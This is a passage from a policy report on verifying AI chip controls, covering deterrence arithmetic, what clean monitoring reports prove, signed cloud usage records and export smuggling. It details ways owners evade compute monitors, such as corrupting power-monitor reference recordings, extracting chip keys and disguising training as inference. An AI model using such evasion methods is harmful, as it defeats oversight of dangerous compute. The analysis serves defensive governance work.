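The shell company breaks even when the probability of detection is 19/22, or about 86 percent. If caught, its owners lose the proceeds and 2 million more, which hardly worries them if they will probably get away with it. Raising the probability of detection from 10 to 50 percent would be a big engineering achievement, but the shell would still cheat. Money spent on raising the penalty or the cost of defeating the control goes further. If the seller held a refundable deposit of 50 million, which the shell would forfeit if caught, the break-even point would fall to about 26 percent. If a better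 enclosure instead raised the cost of defeating the control from 1 million to 10 million, the break-even point would fall to about 45 percent.

Detection has almost no effect on the state's decision. The state keeps the whole gain even when caught, so certain detection can cost it at most 100 million out of 499 million. Better monitoring still warns other governments and perhaps gives them time to react, but changing the state's choice requires raising *L* or lowering *k*. With certain detection and the same penalty, the state would have to lose about 80 percent of the gain before cheating stopped paying.

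Not every state is in that position. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development, either of which might secretly resume. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts its own program. These values are assumptions, not estimates. A successful secret advance is worth 0.7 more than compliance (*G* − *C* in the condition above), and timely discovery lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2 (the bracket). Cheating is therefore worse than complying once the chance of timely detection exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Gan's countries are easier to deter than the state in the table because a rival's response eliminates the advantage.

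This result depends on timing, because a finding that arrives after the cheater has caught up or pulled ahead leaves the gain in place, and *k* goes back up to 1. Gan calculates the chance of a timely finding as 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), where *m* is the rate of findings per month and *w* is the number of months in which a response would still help. At the start of the pause, *w* is 12 months in the example, so a rate of about 0.032 a month is enough to keep cheating from paying, even though the first finding would take 31 months to arrive on average. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which makes a secret advance faster, and after two years *w* is down to 5.74 months. The same monitoring would then have only about a 17 percent chance of a timely finding, and cheating would pay again.

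An actor can also find cheating unattractive and still have a good chance of getting away with it. At Gan's threshold, 68 percent of secret advances would succeed, and a government would need about six times as much monitoring to hold that to 10 percent. A control that barely deters is therefore not good enough for a verifier that cares whether anybody has cheated.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

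The condition uses the true value of *p*, but an actor decides based on the value it believes. Suppose the exposed firm faces a 40 percent chance of detection but thinks the chance is 5 percent. It expects to gain 13 million by cheating, when its actual expected loss is 29 million. The firm cheats and probably regrets it later, but by then the forbidden job that the regulator wanted to prevent has already run. A control can affect the decision only if the actor knows about it and believes that it works.

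The opposite error is also possible, because the cheater may know more than the verifier. Cankaya notes that an attacker can build a copy of the verification system, practice on it in private, and use only the attacks that reliably work. A verifier who estimated *p* from attacks its own testers thought of would then overestimate it. Cankaya still thinks the attacker's task is hard, because a practiced attack has to get through every layer at once.

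Averages are misleading here too, because a rational cheater will choose the route where the checks are least likely to catch it. If a tap would reveal 90 percent of violations on one cable but violations on the building's second cable have a 5 percent chance of discovery, *p* is 5 percent. But independent checks on the same route raise *p*. Three checks with a 6 percent chance each would together catch about 17 percent of violations, just enough to deter the exposed firm.

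People within a company also have different payoffs. A manager may collect a bonus for shipping a model on time and move to another job before the fine arrives. In that case *G* and *L* fall to different people, and a calculation for the whole firm understates how attractive cheating is to the person deciding. Rules that put the loss on responsible individuals would narrow this gap, as would a whistleblower program that raises *p* by encouraging people who know about the cheating to report it.

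Perhaps the shakiest premise is that detection leads to punishment. If *r* is the chance that the verifier follows a detection with the full penalty and confiscation, the exposed firm's break-even chance of detection becomes 16 percent divided by *r*. If one detection in four leads to punishment, the break-even chance is 63 percent. If fewer than about one in six do, even certain detection would not deter the firm.

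Studies of AI verification offer less on responses to violations than on sensors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, but leaves open how the parties would respond to a violation and what would make that response a deterrent. Gan treats the response as a choice: after a timely discovery, the other country restarts only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the added cost and risk of racing. In Gan's example it is, by 1.2 to 0.8. If it were worth less, the threat to restart would not be credible, and a cheater could work that out in advance. A slow restart also weakens the agreement, which in Gan's main example can hold for reviews up to 18.9 months into the pause, but only up to 10.9 months if a country needs two months to restart.

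Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where imperfect verification still made cheating harder. It is an awkward precedent because the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years after joining.

One reason cheating may go unpunished is that the verifier can't be sure it happened. A mismatch between a fingerprint and its record could come from a covert job, a memory error or faulty checking software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Deterrence weakens if the owner can explain every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice.

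Baker and colleagues note that, as in nuclear non-proliferation, the parties can presume that an owner who refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, or define the refusal as a breach. A contract or treaty could treat unexplained removal of a control the same way. The verifier would then have to show only that the seal was broken or the messages had stopped, which is much easier than showing what the accelerators were computing at the time.

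### One attack or thousands

So far *C* has been a single number, but some attacks cost money once and others cost money for each device. If *F* is the cost of developing an attack, *v* the cost of applying it to one device and *n* the number of devices, then *C* = *F* + *nv*.

Loose retrofits do badly by this measure. A cluster of 2,048 accelerators has 256 servers. If a technician paid 100 dollars an hour needs an hour per server, removing every control costs 25,600 dollars. The 1 million dollars in the worked cases is too high for such a control, unless the owner also has to spend money hiding the work.

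An enclosure could change this if each one took skilled laboratory work to open. At an assumed 5,000 dollars per accelerator, opening the same cluster would cost about 10 million dollars, which would lower the shell company's break-even point from 86 to 44 percent. For a state with 100,000 accelerators, the cost would be 500 million dollars, equal to the entire gain in the example, so cheating would not pay even with no chance of detection. Raising the cost of the attack can therefore deter an actor that better detection can't. That cost can only be raised so far, because no owner will pay more to free an accelerator than an uncontrolled one would cost elsewhere.

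Suppose somebody spends 2 million dollars finding a software flaw in the control and can then use it on every device almost for free. The shell is back at 82 percent, and the state pays 20 dollars per accelerator. With these numbers, the reusable attack is cheaper than the laboratory for any fleet of more than 400 devices, so large owners have the most reason to look for a flaw. Whoever finds one can also sell it, which would put the attack within the budget of actors who could never have developed it.

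Petrie and Aarne add that the number of devices an adversary must compromise depends on its purpose. Stealing a model might require breaking into just one, while escaping a licensing scheme might mean modifying thousands or millions. They say the feasibility of physical attacks at scale depends on how often the modification works, whether enough equipment is available, and how much time and money each modification takes. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit or probe thousands of chips individually, and worries more about a backdoor inserted into a whole production run during design or manufacture.

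That risk also applies to retrofits, particularly under a treaty, where the inspected states may help design the device. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure that a participating state has secretly made vulnerable to one type of laser attack. They think such flaws may be very hard to protect against with confidence. A state that did this would have paid most of *F* before the first device was installed.

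## Work out what a clean report proves

A state that had planted a flaw in an enclosure could open it without triggering the sensors, and the verifier would keep receiving the usual "all OK" signals. Those signals are a clean report, which is any report or absence of alarms that indicates compliance. The third step in judging a retrofit is to ask how likely the same clean report would be if the actor had cheated. If it would be just as likely, the report gives the verifier no reason to think the actor is honest, and any confidence based on it is false assurance.

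### How far a clean report lowers suspicion

In this invented example, a regulator tracks 10,000 servers sold abroad, each carrying a control. Before reading any reports, it thinks that 5 percent of them, or 500, have ended up in places or with users that the rules forbid. Export officials call this diversion. The 9,500 servers that were not diverted report clean 98 percent of the time, with faults accounting for the rest, so they produce 9,310 clean reports. How much a clean report proves then depends mostly on the share of diverted servers that also report clean.

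| Share of diverted servers that report clean | Diverted servers reporting clean | All clean reports | Chance that a server with a clean report is diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 490 | 9,800 | 5.0% |
| 60% | 300 | 9,610 | 3.1% |
| 5% | 25 | 9,335 | 0.3% |

In the top row, the control is useless, so a clean report leaves the regulator as suspicious as before. A clean report from a control that catches two in five diverted servers lowers suspicion only from 5 percent to about 3.1 percent. To lower it to about 0.3 percent, the control has to catch 19 in 20.

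The rule behind the table is Bayes' theorem. If *s* is the suspicion beforehand, *c* the share of cheaters who report clean and *h* the share of honest actors who do, the suspicion after a clean report is

*s* × *c* / (*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *h*)

The ratio *c*/*h* determines how much a clean report lowers suspicion. In the middle row it is 0.61, so a clean report removes more than a third of the suspicion at low starting levels and would lower a regulator's suspicion from 25 percent to 17 percent. The starting level is very uncertain. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who compares chip smuggling to an iceberg because investigators only know about the diversion they have detected. If half of it stays hidden, the total is twice the known amount, and if 90 percent does,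 the total is ten times the known amount.

Repeated clean reports may add little evidence, because a smuggler whose trick works in January will probably find that it works in December too. If 60 percent of smugglers have a reliable trick and the rest have none, the first monthly report catches the rest, and the next eleven add nothing. If each report instead gave the regulator an independent 40 percent chance of catching a diverted server, a year of clean reports would almost rule out diversion.

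### How cheating can leave the report clean

An owner may cheat on hardware that has no control installed. If the owner enrolls 8,000 accelerators and runs the forbidden job on 2,000 others, all 8,000 reports will be clean and truthful. Covering 80 percent of the chips does not give the verifier an 80 percent chance of catching the job, because the owner chooses where to run it.

The gap in coverage could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for big sites, located facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips to an owning company, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably pick out facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 accelerators, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also find that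 the eight treaty proposals they compare give more attention to monitored sites than to finding unmonitored ones. The network gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose does not cover undeclared computing.

A control can also keep reporting after somebody has separated it from the accelerator it is supposed to monitor. A power meter might stay on its original cable while the servers draw electricity from another one. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) explains a similar weakness in location checks. These checks time the chip's answer and use a cryptographic key stored on the chip to prove which chip answered. NVIDIA did not design the feature that protects this key to resist advanced physical attacks. An owner who extracted the key could move the chip abroad and leave a decoy behind to answer in its place.

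Tee and Happel suggest replacing the key with a fingerprint. Manufacturing leaves slight differences between chips of the same model, so when many parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, the order in which they arrive varies from chip to chip. The verifier sends a new random seed each time, so the owner can't replay an old answer. In tests on 24 H200 accelerators, the method identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two runs.

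But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which is very long for a check based on signal timing. An owner who made the function run 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel some 2,900 kilometers through optical fiber and back. Tee and Happel recognize this risk and say the method needs larger trials and repeated red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, before anyone can deploy it with confidence.

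The party being checked may control the keys or the measurements. In the simplest case, a company reports its own figures. Ansari finds that the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

Owning the sensor may not solve this. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 and fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work (idling and running a finished AI model). The monitor flagged readings that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

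Kimpson then introduced errors into the reference recordings. When the recordings left out idling altogether, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly while the chip idled. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the verifier can tell that something is wrong. Another error caused a silent failure. The monitor uses one set of recordings to learn what permitted work looks like and a second set to decide how unusual a reading must be to raise the alarm. When idling was in the second set but missing from the first, the alarm threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so its log was cleaner than the working monitor's.

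An owner could cause a silent failure on purpose, because the verifier has to make the threshold recordings on the owner's chips. Kimpson completely hid one kind of covert training by adding a minute and a half of training to about half an hour of these recordings. The test used a single accelerator and a small model, so the exact amounts may not carry over to a data center, but a quiet monitor probably doesn't rule out covert training there either.

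Scheduled inspections give the owner a cruder way to control the measurement, because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out before the auditors arrive. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a US bill on tracking exported chips lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable safeguard, without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

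Finally, an accurate location report doesn't show who has acquired or is using a chip, or what they are using it for. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treats these as separate checks. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of an accelerator in Singapore, which could be serving a US company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In August 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rent NVIDIA chips overseas, which even a perfect location check would not detect.

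Power readings have the same problem, even when the meter is accurate and untampered. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the data, number format, clock speed and voltage, all of which the owner controls. If a declared job could use anywhere from 60 to 100 kilowatt-hours, the owner can run it on 60 and use the other 40 for hidden work. The meter would then read 100, as it could have if the chip had run only the declared job.

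Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computing could hide this way on NVIDIA's older A100. If every unknown favors the cheater, a clean power record cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity over the period in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster, less precise format. The 1.16 figure is an upper bound, but a schedule designed to match an honest job's energy use still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity.

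### What misplaced trust costs

Ansari warns that proposals which ignore determined opponents may create a false sense of security and delay sturdier alternatives. For off-die retrofits, the sturdier alternative is often a control inside the chip, and chip designers have less reason to start work on one while a retrofit appears to be good enough.

Lawmakers already link chip security to looser export rules. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress, says that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. An amendment text from the US House of Representatives (2026) would have the Commerce Department recommend which restrictions on destination could be relaxed for products that carry the mechanisms. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would permit additional exports of chips that earn a "High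 Security" certificate. These proposals may be worthwhile if the mechanisms work. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund calls location verification proven technology, whereas Feldgoise, who also favors the timing-based version, told Tavenner that it has serious limitations.

With the invented numbers, such a bargain can go wrong. Without any control, the regulator exports 10,000 servers a year and 500 are diverted. It then adopts the control that catches 40 percent of diverted servers, sees thousands of clean reports and doubles its exports. If smugglers still divert 5 percent, they take 1,000 servers. The control flags 400 and misses 600, which is 100 more than were diverted before. The regulator could have raised exports by about two-thirds before more than 500 went undetected. With a control that catches 95 percent, only 50 would be missed after the doubling. Some smugglers might give up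 once they knew about the control, which would help, but the regulator could only guess how many.

Cutting inspections has a similar effect. Suppose inspections miss 30 percent of diverted servers, independently of what the control misses, and never wrongly accuse an honest owner. A server that passes both then has just under a 1 percent chance of having been diverted. If the regulator drops inspections because the electronic reports look good, that chance goes back up to 3.1 percent, and the reports won't show the increase.

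### Weak evidence can still guide investigators

Mandatory chip tracking would give the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), some information where it now often has none. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after they are first exported. Avellar adds that BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. Because BIS can visit few sites, any hint about which ones to visit would help. Hoefer therefore goes too far in calling mandatory tracking "regulatory theater" that would burden honest companies and barely trouble smugglers.

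Avellar therefore suggests using cheap timing checks first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks odd. CSET's researchers reached a similar view. Of the five types of location check they assessed, only physical inspections and timing-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a follow-up, and says location checks could produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, though nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

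The argument is much stronger for alarms than for clean reports. Even with the control that misses 60 percent of diverted servers, an alarm raises the probability of diversion from 5 percent to about 51 percent, so inspectors who follow alarms would find roughly ten times as many diverted servers per inspection as inspectors who pick at random. A weak control can help inspectors decide where to look first, but its clean reports give them little reason to stop looking elsewhere.

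An agency that only follows alarms will never visit the 300 diverted servers that report clean, or learn that they exist. It should reserve some visits for randomly chosen servers with clean reports, both to catch smugglers and to measure how well the control works. If the control misses 60 percent of diverted servers, inspecting 100 servers with clean reports would turn up at least one diverted server about 96 percent of the time, provided the inspectors recognize it. If the control misses 5 percent, they would find one only about 24 percent of the time.

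### An acceptance test

Before anybody loosens a license or cancels an inspection because of clean reports, the control should pass four checks.

- The verifier audits coverage. It compares the list of enrolled accelerators with production, sales and import records, and publishes the share that is missing. Accelerators outside the list count as unknown, and the verifier does not assume that they resemble the enrolled ones.
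- People independent of both the vendor and the owner try to cheat while keeping the report clean. Easy tests are not enough: in Kimpson's experiment, a monitor that had gone blind to one kind of hidden training still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training. The number of attempts matters too. Twenty failures in a row only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the attacks succeed less than about 14 percent of the time. Supporting the 5 percent figure in the example would take 59.
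- The verifier reconciles the reports with a second source that the owner cannot corrupt in the same way. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported from NVIDIA. Only somebody holding both counts could raise that question. For power readings, a verifier that can rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions can, with the tightest set of restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues consider, cut the possible hidden work from 1.16 of capacity to 0.059.
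- The parties agree in advance what happens when reports stop. The verifier records a missing report as missing, never as clean, and a timetable sets the consequences, for example an explanation within two days, an inspection within two weeks, and no further chips or spare parts if the owner refuses. The timetable should also say who decides when the owner blames a breakdown.

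## Clouds that want records others can check

A cloud provider that intends to follow the rules has a commercial reason to pass such tests, because it needs regulators, customers and insurers to believe its records. It could still remove a control, but that matters less than it does for any other actor, because the provider would lose the evidence it installed the control to produce.

### What the provider would lose

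US export rules increasingly require chip buyers to know their customers. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows certain exports to China only if the recipient screens its customers to keep barred users from accessing the chips remotely. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes other approvals that came with security and reporting requirements.

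In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended this to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers must look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100s. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license or face restrictions on future exports. A provider near the threshold needs to show how much it rented and to whom.

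Evidence from other industries suggests that this kind of pressure works if somebody checks compliance. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes changed firms' incentives with audits, penalties and the threat of withdrawing benefits, and they worked less well when verification or enforcement was underdeveloped.

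A provider's financial incentive to switch off a control is roughly what the control costs to run. Suppose a provider charges 3 dollars per accelerator-hour, an invented price, for a job that brings in 8.3 million dollars. If the control slows the job by 1 percent, removing it saves about 83,000 dollars, which isn't worth it if the chance of losing the contract as a result exceeds 1 percent. If the control slows the job by 12 percent, that chance has to exceed 12 percent. The real thresholds are lower because the provider would also risk its other customers and its license, but an expensive control still relies more on the provider's good intentions than a cheap one does.

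### One record from start to finish

Suppose a customer rents 2,048 accelerators, in 256 DGX B300 servers, and trains a model on them for 56 days. The run uses 2,048 × 56 × 24 = 2,752,512 accelerator-hours, often called chip-hours by cloud companies. Months later, a regulator wants to check the provider's report of the run.

**Device identity.** Each accelerator needs an identity that is hard to copy. According to the cloud provider Verda's *Confidential computing*, the manufacturer fuses a unique cryptographic identity into each chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a procedure in which the device keeps a private signing key and the verifier receives the matching public key before any measurements begin. The record will list more than 2,048 identities. At the failure rate from Meta's training run, a job of this size has about 55 unexpected hardware failures. If the provider swaps in a spare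 server each time, up to 440 more accelerators will appear in the record, and an auditor should be able to match each swap to a repair ticket.

**Measured software.** The record also has to show which program took the readings. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operator's administrators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads, called a measurement, and signs it. The auditor compares this fingerprint with that of the approved version. Because the measurement covers what loaded at launch, each of the 55 or so restarts needs a new one.

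**Usage counters.** The approved program then records how long each accelerator was busy, and perhaps its clock cycles and energy use. The running total should only be able to increase, so nobody can wind it back. This is the least developed step. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't cover how much work an accelerator has done, so the provider has to rely on the program for that.

Chip-hours are enough to answer some questions without any information about the customer's model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. An H100 performs at most about 0.99 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, so 2.75 million H100-hours would give at most 9.8 × 10^24 operations, just under that threshold. Using 8-bit numbers would double that maximum, so the record needs to include the accelerator model and, if possible, the number format.

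Once an hour, the program signs a record containing the accelerator's identity, the software fingerprint, the time and the counter readings. The record also includes a fresh random number from the auditor, to prevent replays, and a fingerprint of the previous record, which links the records in a chain.

One record per accelerator per hour makes 2.75 million records, which at a kilobyte each would fit on a cheap memory stick. The provider keeps the records and sends the auditor one fingerprint of the whole collection every day, so the auditor could detect any later change or deletion.

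In a later audit, the auditor checks the signatures, looks for gaps in the chain and compares the software fingerprints with the approved list. Valid signatures show only that the approved program produced the records, so the auditor also compares a random sample of the 14,336 server-days (256 servers × 56 days) with other evidence. If 1 percent of server-days had false records and the comparison always exposed them, a sample of 300 would catch at least one about 95 percent of the time.

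### Checking the record against bills, power and traffic

| Evidence | What the auditor should find for this run | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed counters | About 2.62 million busy chip-hours | Accelerators busy while the provider reported them idle |
| Billing | 2,752,512 chip-hours charged to one customer | Rented accelerators missing from the report |
| Electricity | About 4.0 million kilowatt-hours | Large blocks of unreported work |
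| Network logs | Heavy traffic among all 256 servers, little to others | One large run reported as several small ones |

The counters and the bill should not match exactly, because customers pay for reserved time. If each of the 55 failures stopped the whole job for an hour, the failures would account for about 113,000 idle chip-hours. A few slow starts could cause the remaining 20,000 or so, which is 0.7 percent of the total. A gap of 300,000 would need a better explanation.

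The electricity figure assumes that the servers average 80 percent of their full 14.5-kilowatt draw. Suppose a manager reports that half the cluster stood idle. If an idle server uses a quarter of full power, the site should have used only 2.6 million kilowatt-hours, and the extra 1.4 million is too much to explain as measurement error. Hiding 16 servers would change the total by only about 4 percent, which ordinary variation in load could explain. But if somebody paid for those servers, they would appear on the bill.

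Bills and electricity readings are useful partly because the customer also has the invoice and the utility has its own meter data for the site. Usually only the provider has the network logs. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a network card or switch has information only about the devices directly connected to it, so the provider has to combine logs from many switches to show how large a job was. Parties who distrust the provider would want their own network taps, but a domestic regulator can usually start with the provider's logs.

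### What is ready in late 2026

Cloud companies already collect most of the billing evidence, which Ansari rates as deployable now because they use chip-hours, accelerator types, network layouts and power draw for billing and fraud detection. Much of the remaining work is agreeing on a format and getting an outsider to hold the fingerprints.

Workload classification, which uses such data to work out whether a job is AI training, is ready for some purposes, but older accuracy figures for it warrant caution. Ansari cites classifiers built before 2025 on data from MIT's Supercloud cluster that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody had tested them on customers who deliberately disguised their work.

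Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, have since run that kind of test. They took nine kinds of reading every second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine models of NVIDIA accelerator, and tried 20 families of disguise. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate overall. When they withheld each family in turn from its training, it still caught an average of 95.2 percent of the disguised jobs. That figure excludes attackers who had studied the classifier, against whom detection of a new disguise fell to between 43 and 87 percent. The worst case mixed ordinary use of a model with LoRA, a light form of training that updates only small add-ons to the model. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran across several accelerators. A 2,048-accelerator run falls in that category, which is easier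 to detect, although the largest test used only eight accelerators.

The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the half-minute windows in which no training took place. If those errors were spread evenly, an honest customer running one accelerator all day would trigger it about 88 times. A provider should look for patterns lasting hours, then ask the customer about them before doing anything else.

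Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the readings are genuine. This is reasonable for tenants who rent accelerators, because they usually can't tamper with the provider's own monitoring. A regulator who doubts the provider could add a separate sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and distinguished training, other AI work and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. The probe doesn't depend on the operator's software, but the regulator needs physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. For a provider that wants to comply, occasional spot checks with a probe seem more proportionate than continuous monitoring.

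Trusted execution environments have changed quickly. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing for accelerators encrypts a customer's data and model so that the cloud's staff can't read them. In April 2026 Ansari still wrote that it couldn't cover jobs on several accelerators, but Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, have since measured it on eight B200s in one server. With good settings, it slowed the use of finished models by about 1 to 3 percent. It slowed training by 10 to 13 percent because the accelerators had to encrypt the data they exchanged.

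NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends this protection across a rack of 72 accelerators. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Lambda and other clouds as adopters of NVIDIA's technology. In a 2026 Business Wire press release, EQTY Lab describes signed records made by combining this protection with a separate processor on the network card, and says the cost is near zero. Its product is for overseeing AI agents, though, not for reporting training runs.

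The example run is much larger than any of these tests. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. A provider could have each of the 256 servers attest to its own software today, but there is no good public figure for the cost of protecting the whole job. Commercial attestation is also not built to withstand an owner with unrestricted physical access to the machines.

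### Whom the records deter

An administrator might lend idle accelerators to a friend overnight and edit the logs in the morning. If the records are chained and a daily fingerprint is held elsewhere, editing them no longer hides the job. The administrator would have to stop recording while the job ran, which would leave a gap that the employer wants to know about. A removable control works almost as well as a fixed one here, because the employer runs the building and would notice if the control were missing.

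Tenants who misdescribe their work would have to disguise it, which is expensive. Suppose a customer rents accelerators, says they are for running a chatbot, and trains a model on them instead. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training as ordinary use slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. If the slowdown were the same on a large cluster, a customer who wanted 2.75 million chip-hours of useful training would have to rent between 3.8 and 9.0 million. At 3 dollars per chip-hour, the disguise would add between 3 and 19 million dollars to the bill, and the customer might still get caught and lose the account.

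A manager at the provider may want to understate the size of a run, perhaps to stay below a threshold or avoid an awkward conversation with a regulator. When companies report their own figures, this can be as easy as changing a number in a spreadsheet. With signed records, the manager has to make the counters, the customer's invoice and the electricity data agree, which means involving people in several departments. The manager can also no longer claim that the figure was an honest estimate. This protection depends on the company as a whole wanting accurate records, because leaders who decide to cheat can leave servers out of the system entirely.

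### What a signed record leaves out

The regulator could miss most of the training even if every record in the example were genuine. A customer could rent a third of the accelerators from each of three clouds, and each cloud would truthfully report 917,504 chip-hours. If reporting began at a million chip-hours, none would have to report anything. The customer could also do some of the work on its own servers, which no cloud's billing system covers, or run the parts one after another.

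For treaty verification, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud's many customers might all be one actor splitting up its work. That is too suspicious for everyday regulation, where most customers really are separate, but somebody still has to know who is behind each account and add up the totals. Ansari describes a proposal for clouds to track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. With a warning at half a million chip-hours, all three clouds in the example would issue one, and a regulator who compared the names would find the run. Morrison Foerster explains that the November export rule counts data centers together when they are networked to work as a whole. Two unconnected clouds could still each stay below the limit.

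Splitting a training run between distant sites slows it down, though less than it used to. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. As this kind of training improves, a single provider's record covers less of a run.

Usage records also show little about the content of the work. The same chip-hours could go into a harmless translation model or one trained on dangerous biological data. Trusted execution environments might eventually let customers prove facts about their training data without revealing it, but Ansari considers that a research problem for now.

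### Objections about privacy, secrets and cost

Records that reassure a regulator could also help a government watch people it dislikes. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hardware monitoring could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their readings describe physical effects and contain no model, data or code. This reply is sound but incomplete, because their classifier is designed to infer what customers are doing from those readings, and finer measurements reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover the designs of AI models and text that users had typed.

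A provider can reduce the risk by keeping less data. The classifier could run inside the provider's data center, sign a result such as "training, 56 days", and delete the second-by-second readings after a fixed period. That period has to be long enough for an auditor to test a sample. Deleting the readings would take away some of the regulator's ability to reopen old cases, which seems acceptable for ordinary commercial customers. Rules about who may request the remaining records, and for what purpose, matter at least as much as the technology.

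The records could also expose trade secrets. A competitor who learned that a developer had rented 2,048 accelerators for eight weeks could guess a lot about its next model. The daily fingerprints reveal nothing useful on their own, and the auditor needs to open only the sampled records. Sending data to a supplier is more sensitive, because a service like NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence shows the chip seller how busy its customers are. NVIDIA has published the monitoring program's source code, and owners can save sample output to see what it collects, but they still have to trust NVIDIA with the data.

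Confidential computing would keep the customer's model secret even from the cloud, but it makes monitoring harder. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's detailed profiling tools are disabled by design in this mode. In their setup, the accelerator's driver also ran inside the customer's protected machine. A provider would therefore have to persuade customers to include its metering program in the measured software, or rely on power, billing and network data collected outside that machine.

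The most practical objection to confidential training is its cost. It would slow the example run by 10 to 13 percent, adding six to eight days, or about a million dollars at 3 dollars per chip-hour. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong high-level support. Confidential training is therefore too expensive for routine record-keeping, unless the customer wants the secrecy anyway.

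A cheaper version would run only the metering program in a trusted execution environment, on the server's ordinary processor, and leave the training job alone. Collecting Rahman and Tajdari's readings doesn't measurably slow the accelerator. The provider could still feed the program false readings, so the regulator would rely on bills, electricity data and the provider's wish to keep its license. That is probably enough for a provider that intends to comply.

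## Smugglers and resellers

A cloud company that keeps its controls on wants people to trust its records for years, while a smuggler needs the records to look right only for weeks or months. The buyer may not need secrecy. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, and reporters have found dozens of vendors there who offer them. People outside China do most of the hiding, so a retrofit can reduce diversion only by affecting them or their suppliers.

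### From the factory to the buyer

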